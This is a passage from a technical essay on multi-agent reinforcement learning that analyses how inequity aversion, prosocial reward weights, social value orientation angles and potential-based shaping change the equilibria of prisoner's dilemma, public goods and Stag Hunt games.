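A second equilibrium raises the problem of which one the agents will play. A standard criterion is risk dominance. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to take either action. Against such an opponent, the two actions earn on average

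- cooperate: (3 − 5α)/2
- defect: (5 − 5β + 1)/2 = (6 − 5β)/2.

Cooperation does better if 3 − 5α > 6 − 5β, which simplifies to β > 0.6 + α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least β, so this never holds in their model. Aversion to being ahead makes mutual cooperation stable, but it comes with an equal or stronger aversion to being behind, which makes cooperating riskier.

How confident would Row have to be? If Column cooperates with probability q, cooperating is the better choice when q exceeds

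(1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1).

For α = β = 0.6 this threshold is 0.8, and a higher α raises it. Even in the most favourable case the assumptions allow, with α equal to β and both close to 1, Row must expect cooperation with probability above two thirds.

A designer can set weights outside the limits that economists chose to describe people, because nothing in the training code enforces those limits. For example, β = 0.7 and α = 0 give an agent a large guilt penalty and no envy penalty. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1.5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 1.25, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant.

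The result also depends on how many agents receive the term. Suppose Row has β = 0.6 and Column has no added term. Column defects whatever Row does, and Row's best response is to defect, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt make the same point about the prisoner's dilemma and add that the order of moves matters. If Column moves first and knows that Row will copy its move, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates even though it is purely selfish. One inequity-averse agent is then enough if it moves second, and there is no longer any uncertainty about which equilibrium to play.

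### Contributing to a public good

Fehr and Schmidt analyzed the group version of this problem. Each of n players decides how much of an endowment to put into a common project. Every unit contributed pays m to each player, including the contributor, where m is below 1 but above 1/n. A contributor therefore loses 1 − m on each unit, so selfish players contribute nothing, even though the group as a whole would gain from each contribution.

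For an inequity-averse player, a unit contributed returns m in money. If the player was ahead of everyone else, it also reduces that lead by one unit, which is worth β. This is the most that fairness can add, so a player with m + β < 1 contributes nothing whatever the others do. Contributing can be worthwhile only if

m + β ≥ 1.

The 1999 article discusses an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which groups of four played with m = 0.4, so β would have to be at least 0.6. When there are two players and each contributes everything or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects. The condition β ≥ 1 − m is then the same as the earlier rule that β must be at least the gain from defecting divided by the lead it creates.

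Meeting this condition is not enough if some members of the group will free-ride. Suppose k of the n players contribute nothing and the rest all contribute the same amount. A contributor who holds back one unit saves 1 − m. It also closes one unit of its gap to each free-rider, which is worth αk/(n − 1), but gets one unit ahead of each of the other contributors, which costs β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1). Continuing to contribute is a best response only if the cost is at least as large as the two gains together. Rearranged, this gives Fehr and Schmidt's condition for an equilibrium with contributions:

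k/(n − 1) < (m + β − 1)/(α + β).

With four players, m = 0.75 and one free-rider, the left side is 1/3. If the three others have α = β = 0.8, the right side is about 0.34, and they can keep contributing. If α rises to 1 while β stays at 0.8, the right side drops to about 0.31, and they no longer can. With m = 0.4, one free-rider among four is too many whatever α and β are. Fehr and Schmidt prove that no one contributes in equilibrium once k/(n − 1) exceeds m/2, and here 1/3 exceeds 0.2. They use this result to explain why contributions die out in laboratory games of this kind even though some people care about fairness. Across the studies they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the last round.

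When players can punish each other, a high α can help cooperation rather than hinder it. Suppose one of two players has fallen behind a free-rider and can pay c to reduce the free-rider's payoff by 1. The gap narrows by 1 − c, which is worth α(1 − c) to the punisher, so punishing is worthwhile if α(1 − c) > c. With α = 1, a player would punish at any cost below 0.5, whereas a selfish player would never pay to punish. The threat of punishment can deter free-riding, and Fehr and Schmidt show that one sufficiently inequity-averse player can sometimes enforce full contributions from an otherwise selfish group.

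Punishment also matters for interpreting the inequity-aversion weights used in machine learning. Hughes and colleagues swept over α and β and found their strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, these weights lower the gain from defecting on a cooperator only from 2 to 1.75 and raise the gain from defecting on a defector from 1 to 26, so defection still dominates. Any effect such weights have on cooperation must come from features that the two-by-two table lacks, such as the ability of agents in Harvest and Cleanup to fine one another.

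### Weighting the other agent's reward

A simpler prosocial term adds a share of the other agent's reward, with no comparison between the two. Agent i then learns from

Uᵢ = xᵢ + w xⱼ,

where w is the weight on the other agent. Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma become 3 + 3w for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 5w for cooperating with a defector and 1 + w for mutual defection.

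Against a defector, cooperating is the better choice when 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. If w is below 1/4, defection dominates and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If w is above 2/3, cooperation dominates and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

In between, the best response to a cooperator is to defect and the best response to a defector is to cooperate. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. At w = 0.5 the payoffs are:

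| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In each pure equilibrium, one agent cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator gets an extrinsic reward of 0 and the defector gets 5. Their total of 5 is higher than the 2 they would get under mutual defection, but the cooperator is worse off than it was in the original game. It still has no reason to switch, because its subjective reward is 2.5, all of it from the other agent's reward, and defecting would reduce that to 1.5. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w). At w = 0.5, this probability is 2/3 and each agent's extrinsic reward averages about 2.56, less than the 3 each would get under mutual cooperation.

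Some designers instead split each reward, so that an agent keeps a share 1 − λ of its own and receives a share λ of the other's. This is the same game up to scale, with w = λ/(1 − λ), and the thresholds become λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4. Cooperation is therefore a best response in every case only if an agent keeps at most 60% of its own reward. Willis and colleagues call this limit the self-interest level.

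Setting w to 1 gives each agent the sum of both rewards, as in Garrido-Merchán's example, where cooperation was the best response whatever the other agent did. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. The agents now have identical payoffs, so their interests no longer conflict.

As with inequity aversion, giving the term to only one agent can produce a very different result. If Row has w = 0.8 and Column has w = 0, Row always cooperates and Column always defects, so Row's extrinsic reward is 0 and Column's is 5. Column would earn only 3 by cooperating too. This case fits Kelley and Thibaut's remark, which McKee and colleagues quote, that in a number of games, when one person adopts a prosocial transformation, the other does better by following the given matrix than by adopting the transformation too.

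Chicken appears here because of the particular payoffs. Against a cooperator, the threshold for w is the gain from defecting divided by what the defection costs the other agent, which is 2/3. Against a defector, the threshold is 1/4, since defecting gains 1 and costs the other agent 4. Weights between the two thresholds produce Chicken when the first is higher and a Stag Hunt when the second is higher. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 4 and that for mutual defection to 2 swaps the thresholds, so a weight of 0.5 then produces a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In a two-player public goods game with all-or-nothing contributions, the thresholds coincide, so raising w takes the game straight from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which cooperation dominates.

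Changing the scale on which the designer measures rewards can have the same effect. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each agent the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight times the logarithm of the other's. Logarithms make a loss count for more when it falls on an agent that has little, which is meant to prevent efficient but very unequal outcomes. They derive the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium as

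(log T − log R)/(log R − log S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. All the payoffs must be positive, so the present example needs a constant added. With 1 added to each, they are 4, 1, 6 and 2, and the threshold is about 0.29. The linear version would still require 2/3.

Passing this lower threshold guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Between 0.29 and 0.63, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with a defector becomes a best response only when the weight reaches log 2/log 3, about 0.63. Most of the range of weights that produces Chicken with linear rewards produces a Stag Hunt with logarithmic ones. The thresholds also depend on the constant added to each payoff. Adding 10 instead of 1 raises the first threshold to about 0.55, but would make no difference with the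 linear term.

### From weights to angles

Psychologists often express social value orientation as an angle. On a graph with an agent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the angle gives the direction in which the agent most prefers to move. An agent that gives weight 1 to its own payoff and w to the other's has an angle of arctan w. The angle is 0° for a selfish agent and 45° for one that maximises the sum of the two payoffs. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 for w correspond to about 14° and 34°.

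These angles look directly comparable with those measured in people. The standard instrument is the Slider Measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced. A participant divides money six times between themselves and a stranger, choosing each time from a range of possible splits. The score is

arctan[(mean given to the other − 50)/(mean kept − 50)].

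*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an online sample of Americans who took the measure in six waves between 2015 and 2019, starting with 1,009 people. The mean score was 23.86°, with a standard deviation of 13.96°. Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 60, 0, 100 and 20. These are the payoffs used here multiplied by 20, so the thresholds are the same. If the mean score is taken at face value, the average participant would be playing Chicken.

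That reading fails for two reasons. First, the scores cluster near 10° and 35°, so the mean describes relatively few people. Second, a Slider score is not the arctangent of a weight. Someone who maximises xᵢ + w xⱼ prefers one end of each range to the other, except at a few exact weights where they are indifferent. Across the six ranges, any w between 0 and about 0.41 leads to the same six choices and a score of 7.82°, while any w between about 0.43 and 1 gives 37.09°. People with w = 0.1 and w = 0.3 would therefore get the same score, although the first weight leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact and the second turns it into Chicken.

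A high score also does not show which transformation a person applies. According to Murphy and colleagues, a participant who always minimises inequality scores 37.48°, and one who always maximises the joint payoff scores between 37.09° and 52.91°. Both count as prosocial, but Murphy and colleagues regard their motives as substantially different and added nine items to tell them apart. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inequality minimiser would answer defection with defection, while the joint-payoff maximiser would cooperate regardless. This may help explain why the angle predicts behaviour only loosely. Among 100 people who completed the Slider Measure and then played one anonymous round of the dilemma, the angle's correlation with cooperating was 0.239.

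### Aiming at a target angle

McKee and colleagues use an angle in another way. They first compute a reward angle from what the agents actually received,

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward),

and then penalise the agent for any distance between this and a target angle θ*, which they call its social value orientation:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − v |θ* − θ|.

Here rᵢ is the extrinsic reward and v is the weight on the penalty. The original symbol for this weight is w, but w is used above for the weight on the other agent's reward. A later paper, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), likewise defines the orientation by a target distribution between an agent's reward and the rewards of others.

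In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both have a reward angle of 45°. Defecting on a cooperator gives 0°, since the other agent gets nothing, and cooperating with a defector gives 90°. McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations with targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. The table shows Row's payoffs under each target.

| Outcome | Reward angle | Target 0° | Target 45° | Target 90° |
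|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45° | 3 − 45v | 3 | 3 − 45v |
| Row alone defects | 0° | 5 | 5 − 45v | 5 − 90v |
| Row alone cooperates | 90° | −90v | −45v | 0 |
| Both defect | 45° | 1 − 45v | 1 | 1 − 45v |

With a target of 45°, cooperating with a cooperator is a best response when 45v is at least 2, which means v is at least about 0.044. Defecting against a defector is still better than cooperating by 1 + 45v, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. An agent described as having an orientation of 45° may therefore either add up both rewards, in which case cooperation dominates, or aim for a reward angle of 45°, in which case mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any weight.

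In this table, the target term is equivalent to inequity aversion because its payoffs match Fehr and Schmidt's with α and β both equal to 9v. Mutual cooperation becomes risk-dominant only if β exceeds 0.6 + α, which is impossible when the two weights are equal. Against an opponent equally likely to take either action, defecting is better by 1.5 whatever v is.

A target of 90°, which McKee and colleagues call altruistic, gives a sequence of games like that of the linear weights. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while v is below 1/45 (about 0.022) and is Chicken between 1/45 and 2/45. Above 2/45, cooperation dominates. A target of 0°, which they call individualistic, penalises an agent whenever the others earn anything, and it raises the gain from defecting by 45v against either action. Linear rewards with an angle of 0°, by contrast, leave the original game unchanged.

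A target angle also makes the result sensitive to the units of reward. Inequality penalties and weighted rewards grow in proportion to the payoffs, so their thresholds do not depend on scale. The reward angle depends only on the ratio between payoffs. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, the angles stay the same but the temptation to defect grows from 2 to 20, so v has to be ten times larger to offset it. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the threshold. If the constant is 10, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 15 and the other gets 10, which is an angle of about 34°. That is only about 11° from the 45° target, so the threshold for v quadruples to about 0.18.

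The effect of a given weight also depends on the unit of the angle. The threshold is 0.044 for angles in degrees and about 2.5 for angles in radians. McKee and colleagues used weights of 0.2 in a variant of Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 45° target, both weights would produce a Stag Hunt if the angles were in degrees, but neither would in radians.

### Which game each term produces

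The next table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 when both agents receive the same term. It lists only pure-strategy equilibria and omits the thresholds at which an agent is indifferent between two actions.

| Added term | Parameter range | Resulting game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | β below 0.4, any α | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
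| Inequity aversion | β between 0.4 and 1, any α | Stag Hunt | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Weight w on the other's reward | w below 1/4 (angle below 14°) | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Weight w on the other's reward | w between 1/4 and 2/3 (14° to 34°) | Chicken | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Weight w on the other's reward | w above 2/3 (above 34°), including the sum of both rewards | Cooperation dominates | Both cooperate |
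| Target angle of 0° | Any v | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Target angle of 45° | v below 0.044 per degree | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Target angle of 45° | v above 0.044 per degree | Stag Hunt | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Target angle of 90° | v below 0.022 per degree | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Target angle of 90° | v between 0.022 and 0.044 per degree | Chicken | One cooperates, the other defects |
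| Target angle of 90° | v above 0.044 per degree | Cooperation dominates | Both cooperate |

Each of these terms leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium when its weight is small enough. With β = 0.39, an agent gains only 0.05 instead of 2 by defecting on a cooperator, but there is still no cooperative equilibrium.

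## Creating a cooperative equilibrium or selecting one that already exists

The thresholds so far assume that the agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. If they play it repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, the original rewards may already support a cooperative equilibrium. A reward term may then only help the agents reach that equilibrium rather than create it.

### Cooperation under the original rewards

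Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and no last round. Each follows grim trigger, a policy of cooperating until the other agent defects and always defecting after that.

While both cooperate, each gets 3 per round. An agent that defects gets 5 instead, a gain of 2, but from the next round on it gets 1 instead of 3. Discounted to the round of the defection, these later losses add up to

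2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is a best response if the losses are at least as large as the gain of 2, which means 2γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 0.5. Carrying out the punishment is also a best response, since an agent facing permanent defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. No policy can punish more harshly, because an agent can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. So when γ < 0.5, no pair of policies can sustain mutual cooperation in every round.

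Garrido-Merchán derives the same threshold and concludes that an experiment in which agents defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm. The threshold also depends on how defection is punished. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's previous action, punishes a single defection for only one round, so an agent facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0. At γ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation, and its advantage disappears only at γ = 2/3. Cooperation also requires memory, because agents whose policies ignore earlier rounds can sustain only mutual defection.

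The game has many equilibria when agents are patient and have memory. According to the folk theorem, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each agent more than 1, belongs to some equilibrium if γ is high enough. Garrido-Merchán's examples include 3 for each agent, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. We therefore learn very little from knowing that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game. The useful question is which one they reached, known as the problem of equilibrium selection.

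It is easiest to see with only two policies, permanent retaliation and unconditional defection. At γ = 0.6 their discounted payoffs are:

| | Column retaliates | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row retaliates** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Row always defects** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. Retaliation, which starts by cooperating, is the better choice only if the other agent is at least 50% likely to choose it too. Two learners that start by mostly defecting may therefore keep defecting, even though their own rewards would support cooperation.

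### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping can help such learners because it is equivalent to giving them different initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003) proved this for a single Q-learner in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several.

The earlier example, with a potential of 10 for the state after mutual cooperation and γ = 0.9, illustrates the equivalence. A shaped agent whose estimates all start at 0 receives 3 + 9 = 12 the first time both agents cooperate, so it raises its estimate for cooperating towards 12. An unshaped agent receives only 3, but if its initial estimate for the next state is 10, it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 and also updates towards 12. On the final step, shaping subtracts 10 from the shaped agent's reward, while the unshaped agent corrects its initial estimate of 10 towards 0, so both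 lower their estimates by the same amount.

The two agents also choose actions alike under the usual selection rules, which are greedy (always take the action that looks best), ε-greedy (the same, with occasional random actions) and softmax (the better an action looks, the more likely it is to be chosen). Wiewiora concluded that in a task with a manageable number of states, a designer should set the initial estimates instead of changing the rewards. In such a task, setting those estimates can achieve everything that potential-based shaping does. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that the equivalence fails for potentials that change over time.

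A single Q-learner that explores enough will eventually correct bad initial estimates, so they affect only how long learning takes. With several learners, the others adapt to an agent's behaviour while it is still correcting its estimates, and the group may settle into a different equilibrium before it finishes. Devlin and Kudenko therefore qualify their theorem by noting that shaped agents may reach a better or worse equilibrium than they would have reached without shaping.

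They tested this in the coordination game described earlier, where a safe branch pays 9 and a risky branch pays 10 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. Pairs of Q-learners played 100,000 episodes, and each experiment had 100 repetitions. Without shaping, the pairs ended up matching 72% of the time. With a potential that rose along the path to a match, the figure was 100%, and after only 2,000 episodes these agents were more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. When the highest potential was on the mismatched state instead, the figure fell to 0% and the agents settled on the safe branch, so a bad potential could keep them from reaching the best equilibrium. Probably the potential drew them into mismatches early on, and the first agent learned from the losses to avoid the risky branch.

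Designers have also used potentials to encourage teamwork in larger games. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* describes shaping schemes that encourage players in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, to keep their distance from team-mates or take on particular roles.

### A social term that pays nothing for cooperation

In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) used a potential to encourage cooperation in the repeated game. Their payoffs were 3, 0, 4 and 1, so defecting on a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5, and γ was 0.9. The agents could see only the previous round, which allows 16 deterministic policies. Three of these are best responses to themselves after every possible history: unconditional defection, permanent retaliation and Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the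 previous round and defects otherwise. The learners made random moves 10% of the time. A stray defection would leave two retaliators stuck in mutual defection, whereas two Pavlov players would defect together for one round and then cooperate again.

The "social reward shaping" term is potential-based, although its name suggests a reward for cooperating. The potential of a state is the long-run payoff from that state when both agents play Pavlov. Ignoring random moves, this is 30 after a round in which the agents acted alike and 28 after a round in which they acted differently. Babes and colleagues used these values as initial estimates, which Wiewiora showed is equivalent to adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* points out that they gave no proof of invariance, but the later theorems cover their term. The agents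 could see the previous round with or without shaping, so both versions have the same states.

How does such a potential favour cooperation? Consider an agent in the state after mutual cooperation whose partner cooperates again. Its shaped reward is

- for cooperating: 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0
- for defecting: 4 + 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −0.8.

With shaping, cooperating looks better by 0.8 as soon as the agent has tried both actions, before it has learned anything about later rounds. Without shaping, defecting looks better by 1 until the agent learns what happens next. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when a potential equals the true optimal values, as this one does if the partner plays Pavlov, how well an agent can exploit it depends on the agent's initial estimates, because the shaped value of a correct action is zero.

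This design depends on the payoff of 4. An agent that defects against a Pavlov player gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when both defect. Cooperation then resumes. If the payoff were 5, the agent would gain 2 immediately, and a loss of 2 one round later could not outweigh that gain when γ is below 1. Babes and colleagues note that a payoff of 5 would require two rounds of memory.

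Babes and colleagues ran 1,000 games of 40,000 rounds and measured average rewards over the last 5,000. Against an unshaped Q-learner, the shaped agent earned 2.25 per round at the 25th percentile of runs, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped agent. The medians were almost identical, at 2.79 and 2.78. Shaping therefore improved the bad runs, while the typical run was already close to mutual cooperation without it. The benefit also depended on learning rates. The shaped agent learned half as fast as its opponent, and Babes and colleagues warn that if the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it instead and loses the advantage.

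The clearest evidence that the payoffs had not changed is that the shaped agent learned to defect against an opponent that always cooperated, earning about 3.97 per round. An agent that gave the opponent's reward a weight w above 1/3 would have cooperated with it, because cooperating would be worth 3 + 3w, more than the 4 from defecting.

Initial Q-value estimates can also produce cooperation without a shaping term. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, with sufficiently optimistic initial values, Q-learners that start by always defecting move through an intermediate policy to the cooperative Pavlov policy and stay there.

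### When a prosocial term only selects

Terms that change payoffs can also select an equilibrium that already exists. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies games in which cooperation is an equilibrium without an added term. Each of two agents either hunts a stag or forages. An agent that hunts gets h if the other also hunts and g if the other forages. An agent that forages gets c if the other hunts and m if the other also forages. Because h > c ≥ m > g, joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria, and joint hunting is better for both agents.

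In their model, a learner estimates the probability that its partner will hunt, chooses its best response, and raises or lowers the estimate after seeing what the partner does. It hunts if the estimate is above a threshold p\*. Two learners that both start above p\* end up hunting, and two that both start below it end up foraging. Now let each agent keep a share 1 − λ of its own reward and receive a share λ of its partner's. (Peysakhovich and Lerer write α for this share.) The threshold becomes

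p\* = [(m − g) − λ(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Their matrix experiments used h = 2 and c = m = 1 and varied g. With g = −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it is at least 75% confident that its partner will hunt. With λ = 0.5, that threshold falls to 37.5%. Joint foraging is still an equilibrium, because an agent that hunts while its partner forages gets 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and it would get 1 by foraging too. The prosocial term keeps both pure equilibria and widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to the better one. It also moves the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent hunts with probability p\*, but Peysakhovich and Lerer set that equilibrium aside because learning pushes agents away from it.

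With other payoffs, the same term removes an equilibrium. Once λ reaches (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is at least as good as foraging whatever the partner does. In the matrix experiments this threshold is 1, so no agent that keeps part of its own reward reaches it. If the payoffs are h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, the threshold is 1/3. At λ = 0.4, an agent that hunts while its partner forages gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, more than the 1 it would get by foraging, so joint foraging is no longer an equilibrium.

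Inequity aversion does less to select the hunting equilibrium here. In the example with g = −2, equal weights of 0.5 on being behind and being ahead lower the threshold only from 75% to 64%. Increasing the weight on being behind to 2 raises the threshold to 78%, because hunting alone leaves an agent 3 points behind. As long as agents mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, the threshold in this game stays above 50% and foraging remains risk-dominant.

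Making one agent prosocial can be enough to move both agents toward hunting together. If the prosocial agent hunts more often, its partner sees this and becomes more willing to hunt too, which raises the prosocial agent's own extrinsic reward. In the matrix experiments, making one of the two agents prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. With five agents, the results depended on who interacted with whom. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network made joint hunting much more likely, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the group's payoff depended on the lowest effort by any agent, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

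Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same broad pattern in three grid games and a modified version of the video game Pong, with λ again at 0 or 0.5. A single prosocial agent made little difference in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. The stag chases the nearest agent, so agents tend to be alone when they first encounter it and to lose reward, and even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. In a variant where the stag fled, agents never learned to hunt, because random exploration seldom led both of them to reach it at the same time.

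In these larger games, it is harder to tell whether the term only selected an equilibrium. In their game Harvest (not the apple game of the same name), a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. With λ = 0.5, an agent gets half a point from a young plant whichever agent picks it, so it has less reason to rush for one. Rushing may no longer be an equilibrium under those rewards. The theorem doesn't settle this because it is about two-by-two games.

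Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against applying their result outside Stag Hunts. In a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a lone prosocial agent. A prosocial agent also does worse than a selfish one if its partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt.

### A bonus that crosses the line

Some prosocial terms create a cooperative equilibrium at one discount factor and select an existing one at another. Suppose each agent receives a bonus of 4 whenever the other cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, mutual cooperation then gives each agent 7 and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 9, while the other two payoffs stay at 0 and 1. Like the earlier reward of 10 for the other agent's cooperation, the bonus does not change either agent's best response in a single round.

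In repeated play, defecting on a partner that retaliates permanently still gains 2 at once, but it also ends the bonuses, so each later round pays 1 instead of 7, a loss of 6. Cooperation is a best response if 6γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 0.25, which is half the discount factor required without the bonus. For a bonus of b, the threshold is 2/(4 + b), so a larger bonus lowers it further but never to zero.

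Between 0.25 and 0.5, the bonus creates a cooperative equilibrium that the original game lacks. Above 0.5, the original game already has this equilibrium, and the bonus makes it easier to reach. The table shows how confident an agent must be that its partner retaliates, rather than always defecting, before retaliation is the better choice.

| Discount factor | Confidence needed under the original rewards | Confidence needed with the bonus |
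|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | Cooperation is not an equilibrium |
| 0.4 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 33% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 2% |

Whether the bonus creates a cooperative equilibrium or selects an existing one also depends on which policies are considered. Tit-for-tat requires a discount factor of at least 2/3 under the original rewards and about 0.29 with the bonus. At γ = 0.6, the threat of permanent retaliation could already sustain mutual cooperation without the bonus, but mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only with it.

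A potential-based version of this bonus would have neither effect on the thresholds. If the state after the partner cooperates had a potential of 4/γ, the agent would gain 4 on entering it and lose 4/γ one round later. That loss discounts to 4 at the time of entry and cancels the gain, so the required discount factor would still be 0.5.

### Converting a prosocial term into potential form

Recent methods make this kind of change to rewards that were not designed as potentials. The methods were developed for intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for things such as exploring or encountering surprises and can distract it from its task. Forbes and colleagues recall an agent that was trained with a bonus for visiting states it could not predict and became "addicted" to watching a screen of flashing random images.

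Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation gives the agent its intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtracts the accumulated intrinsic reward. A second version also normalises the term using the average intrinsic reward. The proof that the optimal policies stay the same requires that the task has episodes and that the reward at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. In two small test environments, the method kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

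Later work widened the range of possible conversions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduces a more general family of methods and proves that it includes every potential-based term that preserves optimal policies. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) replaces restrictions on the term's structure with a correction during training. An older alternative reduces the weight on the added reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes training on the original task.

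These guarantees concern a single agent's optimal policies, but a correction that fully cancels each agent's added reward also preserves best responses, as potential-based shaping does. Suppose a prosocial term gives each agent in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the other's payoff in addition to its own, and a final step then subtracts that added amount, scaled up to offset discounting.

| Row's action, Column's action | Reward in the round | Later subtraction, discounted | Total |
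|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The totals equal the original payoffs, so defection dominates again. A penalty for being ahead also cancels out. With β = 0.6, an agent that defects on a cooperator loses 3 to the penalty and later regains it.

Converting a prosocial term into policy-invariant shaping removes the lasting incentive to cooperate and keeps only the early learning signal. This improves a curiosity bonus, because an agent should not prefer the bonus to its task. But a designer who adds a prosocial term to a one-shot dilemma usually wants agents to give up some of their own reward for the added one, and after conversion they have no reason to. Where cooperation is already an equilibrium, as in a Stag Hunt or a repeated game with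 patient agents, the early signal may be enough for them to learn to cooperate.

Agents may take a long time to learn about the subtraction. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling a reward of 1 from the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the last step. Until an agent's estimates reflect that deduction, the agent may behave as if it could keep the reward.

### Sorting the examples

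The payoffs determine whether a term changes the equilibria, but finding out whether it changes which equilibrium the agents learn requires a comparison with agents trained without it. Devlin and Kudenko, Babes and colleagues, and Peysakhovich and Lerer all made this comparison. For the worked examples in the table, the column gives a prediction about learners that respond to what they expect their partners to do. The rows cover only pure equilibria, and the entries for repeated play compare only permanent retaliation with unconditional defection.

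| | Agents learn the same outcome as before | Agents learn a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The equilibria stay the same** | In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma: a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating; β = 0.39; a bonus of 4 when the other agent cooperates; any prosocial term after conversion | Devlin and Kudenko's good and bad potentials; the Pavlov potential of Babes and colleagues, in the runs it improved; Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix Stag Hunts with λ = 0.5; the bonus of 4 in repeated play at γ = 0.6, for agents between 12.5% and 50% confident |
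| **The equilibria change** | In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma: α = β = 0.6, for agents less than 80% confident that the other will cooperate | Devlin and Kudenko's rewards without a potential, which led agents to mismatch; a weight above 2/3 on the other's reward in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma; the bonus of 4 in repeated play at γ = 0.4, for agents more than 33% confident |

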